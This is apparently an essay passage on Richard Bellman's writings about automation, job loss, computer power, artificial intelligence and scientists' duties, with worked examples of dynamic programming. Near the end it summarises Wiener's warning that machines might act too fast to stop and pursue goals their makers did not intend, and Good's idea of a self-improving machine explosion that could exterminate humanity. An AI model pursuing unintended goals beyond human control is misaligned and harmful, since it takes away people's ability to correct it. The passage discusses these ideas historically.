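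The government's Bureau of Labor Statistics made the projection for 1975. According to Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, its analysts began with the changes between the 1950 and 1960 censuses, then adjusted them for new technology and business practices. He found that the bureau had generally predicted broad occupational trends fairly accurately. Extrapolation, which Bellman had called meaningless, could be quite useful over ten years when experts corrected it for known changes.

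Clerical work began to look less secure about twenty years after Bellman's paper. Silvestri and Lukasiewicz (1985), in *Occupational employment projections*, expected some clerical occupations to grow considerably more slowly up to 1995. Veneri (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 occupational employment projections*, found that the bureau had correctly predicted slow growth or decline in many of them because of computerised office equipment, but that employment in several large clerical occupations had grown faster than expected. The clerical share of all jobs eventually fell, after rising for much of the century.

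Bellman was right about the direction of change in routine office work, but his call for immediate action suggests that he expected trouble sooner. The delay partly fits his own reasoning, since he expected much more advanced computers between 1974 and 1984, and the projected slowdown in clerical jobs began at the end of that period. He was more seriously wrong about total employment. The economy kept creating other jobs while clerical work grew more slowly, and the number of people at work rose from about 70 million in 1964 to about 130 million in 2000.

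Bellman also predicted that automation would reach far up the white-collar scale. If it did so before 2000, professional employment still grew. Professional and technical workers rose from about 12 per cent of employment in 1964 to about 23 per cent in 2000. The number of computer specialists grew from 12,000 in 1960 to about 2.5 million in 2000. However, computers made engineers more productive at design, which helps explain why their profession grew more slowly after 1970.

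## What Bellman said about thinking machines and those who build them

In *Bigger Computers and Better Mathematicians*, written the same month as his warning about automation, Bellman complained that computers were improving too slowly. He thought the most influential people in computing were "overimpressed by the glamour of 'intelligent machines'" and knew too little about what mathematicians and scientists needed, which was speed and memory.

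Bellman was answering the taunt that mathematicians want big computers because they are not clever enough to manage without them. He admitted there was some truth in this but defended brute force. Some problems in engineering, economics and defence are urgent, and a rough answer now is more useful than an elegant one in ten years. Researchers in a new subject also need many worked cases before they can find a theory. Gauss and Legendre discovered the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, by studying tables. In newer subjects, such as turbulence and scheduling, the cases had become too long to work out with pencil and paper.

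Bellman thought the available computers had about a tenth of the speed and fast memory he needed for large classes of realistic problems. He wrote that it had been possible for years to enlarge the fast memory of the IBM 7090, a leading scientific computer, from 32,000 to 1,000,000 numbers for about $3 million per machine. He blamed the industry's short-sightedness for the fact that this had not been done. He thought the government should have begun research five years earlier into computers 100 to 1,000 times as fast, with 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as much fast memory.

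The request for memory is so large because dynamic programming needs a table entry for every combination of values, as with the spare parts. The following figures assume that each quantity can take 31 values.

| Fast memory (numbers stored) | Quantities it can handle | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 3 | 29,791 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 923,521 |
| 32 million | 5 | 28.6 million |
| 32 billion | 7 | 27.5 billion |

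Multiplying the original memory by a thousand allows only two more quantities, and multiplying it by a million allows four more. Bellman had already named this problem the "curse of dimensionality". It helps explain why he also wanted better mathematicians, because he wrote that even "brute force" methods took all their ingenuity.

### Faster computers and fewer jobs

Bellman wanted the government to pay for faster computers, yet he warned that faster computers would speed up the loss of jobs. The two positions are compatible, because his remedy was retraining and he never proposed slowing down computing. His forecast for offices also did not depend on "intelligent machines", because a computer can reorder spare parts without general intelligence.

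Still, he did not mention jobs in *Bigger Computers and Better Mathematicians*. If Congress had paid for the computers and neglected the retraining, it would have worsened the problem he described in his other paper. He also judged the same kind of work very differently in the two papers. His example of a feeble use of computers was preparing telephone bills, which he compared to a mountain that labours and gives birth to a mouse. Billing is a good example of the "paper shuffling" that, in the other paper, he expected machines to take from office workers.

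### The dispute with Simon and Newell

Bellman had objected to talk of thinking machines before. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who worked at RAND, said there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", in a speech quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). They expected that within a "visible future" such machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In the published version, they predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, discover an important mathematical theorem and write worthwhile music, and that much of psychology would come to depend on computers.

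Bellman answered in March 1958 in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*. He recommended a "Principle of Optimism" to anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." He seems to have meant that people who predict a thinking machine run little risk because they can always ask for more time, while a single working machine would refute anyone who called it impossible. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell wrote that Bellman considered their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". This is their summary and may not be his wording.

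The dispute also concerned Bellman's profession. In a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), Simon and Newell argued that operations research had largely been limited to well-structured problems, which a fixed procedure can solve. For other problems they proposed heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but can fail. For example, a chess program that considers only moves that attack a piece saves time but may miss the best move. Bellman's method, dynamic programming, works on well-structured problems, because someone must first specify the state, the possible decisions and the aim. If Simon and Newell were right, faster computers would not be enough to extend it to many of the problems managers face.

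Bellman was right to doubt the ten-year deadline for chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years late. But Simon and Newell were right that a computer could beat the champion. Deep Blue relied heavily on brute force, so its victory also supports Bellman's belief in the value of faster machines.

Bellman was still scornful in his autobiography. In chapter 13, he recalls that the founders of artificial intelligence "proudly planted their flag" and "loudly claimed" to have programs that would think, compose music, translate languages and invest in the stock market. Yu, a computer scientist, asks "Who's the joke now?" after reprinting the passage.

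### The 1978 definition

Bellman nevertheless wrote an introductory book on artificial intelligence, and its definition of the subject became well known. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig quote it in the first chapter of their textbook as "[The automation of] activities that we associate with human thinking", such as decision-making, problem solving and learning. The square brackets indicate that they added the word "automation", so the quotation is poor evidence that Bellman saw artificial intelligence as a continuation of the automation he had written about in 1964.

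Bellman's definition is broad enough to include a program that finds the quickest route or decides when to reorder spare parts, since such a program solves a problem or makes a decision. It leaves open whether the machine is conscious or works like a brain. Russell and Norvig place it under "Thinking Humanly", next to a much stricter 1985 definition by the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote of "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense".

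Its weakness is that it depends on what people associate with thinking, which can change. Most people would have said that the human assistants who calculated the mathematician Euler's tables were thinking, but few would say the same of a pocket calculator.

Bellman gave "learning" a more exact meaning in his own work. In chapter 16 of his autobiography, he says he decided to treat it as "changing an initial probability distribution on the basis of observation". His serious interest in the subject began with a 1930s article by W. R. Thompson on how to introduce a new drug.

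Suppose an old drug cures 65 per cent of patients. A new drug cures either 90 or 30 per cent, and doctors consider both equally likely, so they expect it to cure 60 per cent. A doctor with only one patient to treat should use the old drug, but a doctor with ten should try the new drug on the first.

1. If the first patient recovers, the probability that the new drug is the 90 per cent one rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Its expected cure rate is now 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75 per cent, so the doctor keeps using it.
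2. If the first patient does not recover, the expected cure rate of the new drug falls to 37.5 per cent, and the doctor returns to the old one.
3. The first patient has a 60 per cent chance of recovery. On average, this rule cures 0.6 + 9 × (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.65) = 6.99 patients out of ten. The old drug alone would cure 6.5.

A computer could follow this rule without knowing any medicine. It would still be learning in Bellman's sense, and its task would count as artificial intelligence under his definition.

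### Could computers think?

The definition does not answer the question in the book's subtitle, because people can try to automate thinking without succeeding. Bellman came closer to an answer in *Hierarchies of Control Processes and the Evolution of Consciousness*, a paper from the early 1970s. He argued that anyone who studies thinking must distinguish between its levels and kinds.

Bellman began with control. At the lowest level, a simple device keeps a system on course, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. The device may need supervision, for example by a timer that lowers the thermostat at night, and the householder supervises the timer. Bellman identified levels of consciousness with a hierarchy of this kind. He described instinct as a policy, a ready-made rule for what to do in a given situation. He saw levels in learning too, since people also learn how to learn. On this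 view, a computer might manage some kinds of thinking and not others, so "Can computers think?" has no single answer.

Bellman wrote that existing computers and mathematical methods "cannot yet compete" with the brain in pattern recognition, translation and human communication. He tentatively suggested that these abilities are instincts that evolution had developed over hundreds of millions of years, whereas mathematics was only about 5,000 years old. This might explain why the problems were hard, but it gave no reason to think they would stay unsolved. Computers have since learned to translate well by training on large collections of text.

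### Machine decisions and power

In 1964 Bellman thought computers could make low-level decisions faster and more accurately than office workers. His warnings in these writings were about the mathematics behind machine decisions, not about people relying too much on them. In chapter 17 of his autobiography, he calls it "always dangerous" to interpret the results of a simple model for a complex society.

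One difficulty is the criterion function, a formula that measures how good a sequence of decisions is. Dynamic programming needs one to find the best sequence. In his paper on consciousness, Bellman wrote that many of the most important control processes had either no criterion function or too many.

For example, three patients are waiting at a clinic. Two have minor complaints and need 10 and 20 minutes with the doctor, while the third is seriously ill and needs 60. If the aim is the shortest average wait, the doctor should see the seriously ill patient last, and the average wait is 13 minutes. If the aim is to treat the most serious case first, the average is at least 43 minutes. A computer can work out the best order for either aim, but somebody must first decide which aim matters more.

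Bellman mentioned the political effects of automation in February 1964, but he did not say that it would concentrate power in fewer hands.

### The duties of builders

In *On the Explosion of Automation*, Bellman described experts in operations research, his own field, as earning their living by "removing other people from jobs". He admitted that this was an unpleasant way to think of them but insisted that it was accurate. He did not ask them to stop, or to help the people they displaced.

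Four months later he spoke more directly about responsibility. In *Magic, Mathematics and Mystery*, a talk for control engineers in Palo Alto, Bellman (1964) started from the premise that human beings are the most important things on earth. He argued that people should therefore judge every major activity by its effect on human health, wealth, welfare and happiness. He drew an analogy with control theory, where the choice of criterion function largely determines which policy is best, and he thought scientists should take as much care in choosing their goals.

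He thought much of American science failed this standard. He called Big Science the new "official American state religion", with astronauts as its human sacrifices. He objected to spending $20 billion to $40 billion on space travel and $1 billion on a particle accelerator merely for the glory of science.

Bellman thought curiosity drove scientists, mainly as a cure for boredom. He did not expect them to become selfless, or want them rolling bandages at the local hospital. Instead he appealed to their curiosity, arguing that medicine offered harder and more mysterious problems than physics or space. Control engineers could work on cancer, mental illness, artificial kidneys and hearing aids, or try to explain intelligence and creativity. He took his own advice the following year, when he moved to a university post that included medicine.

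Bellman weakened the talk's argument by conceding that scientists could not yet tell useful facts from useless ones and so had to collect both. This is a good reason to fund some of the research he attacked, though not necessarily so much of it. He also told the engineers that "the people in this audience" would decide which direction civilisation took, although Congress and employers controlled most of the money.

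Bellman did not mention job losses in the talk. An engineer who accepted his test would have to count the harm to displaced workers when judging a large automation project, but Bellman did not draw this conclusion.

In the autobiography, Bellman says the physicist Hans Bethe deserved a statue in every public square for publicly exposing the errors of Edward Teller, who pushed for more nuclear tests. Bellman exaggerates when he claims that Bethe gave up his scientific career to do this, since Bethe went on publishing physics for decades. He also found many professors "rather callous" about what happened to their students after they got their degrees.

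### Wiener and Good

At the end of the Palo Alto talk, Bellman asked whether civilisation would allow "the human use of human beings". The phrase is the title of a 1950 book by Norbert Wiener, whose work Bellman considered more important than that of the computer pioneer John von Neumann.

Wiener had a fear that Bellman did not express. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned that a machine might act too fast for people to stop it, so they had to be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. He also expected that machines that learn could develop strategies their makers had not foreseen. Bellman understood the mathematical side of this problem, since he knew how much depends on the criterion function. But he used the point to criticise scientists' goals, and did not discuss machines that pursue the wrong goal.

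In a 1959 lecture, the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, leading to an "explosion" after which people would no longer need to work. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He returned to the social effects of artificial intelligence in a 1962 essay. Bellman also wrote of an "explosion", but in his version people designed the computers and decided which jobs to automate.
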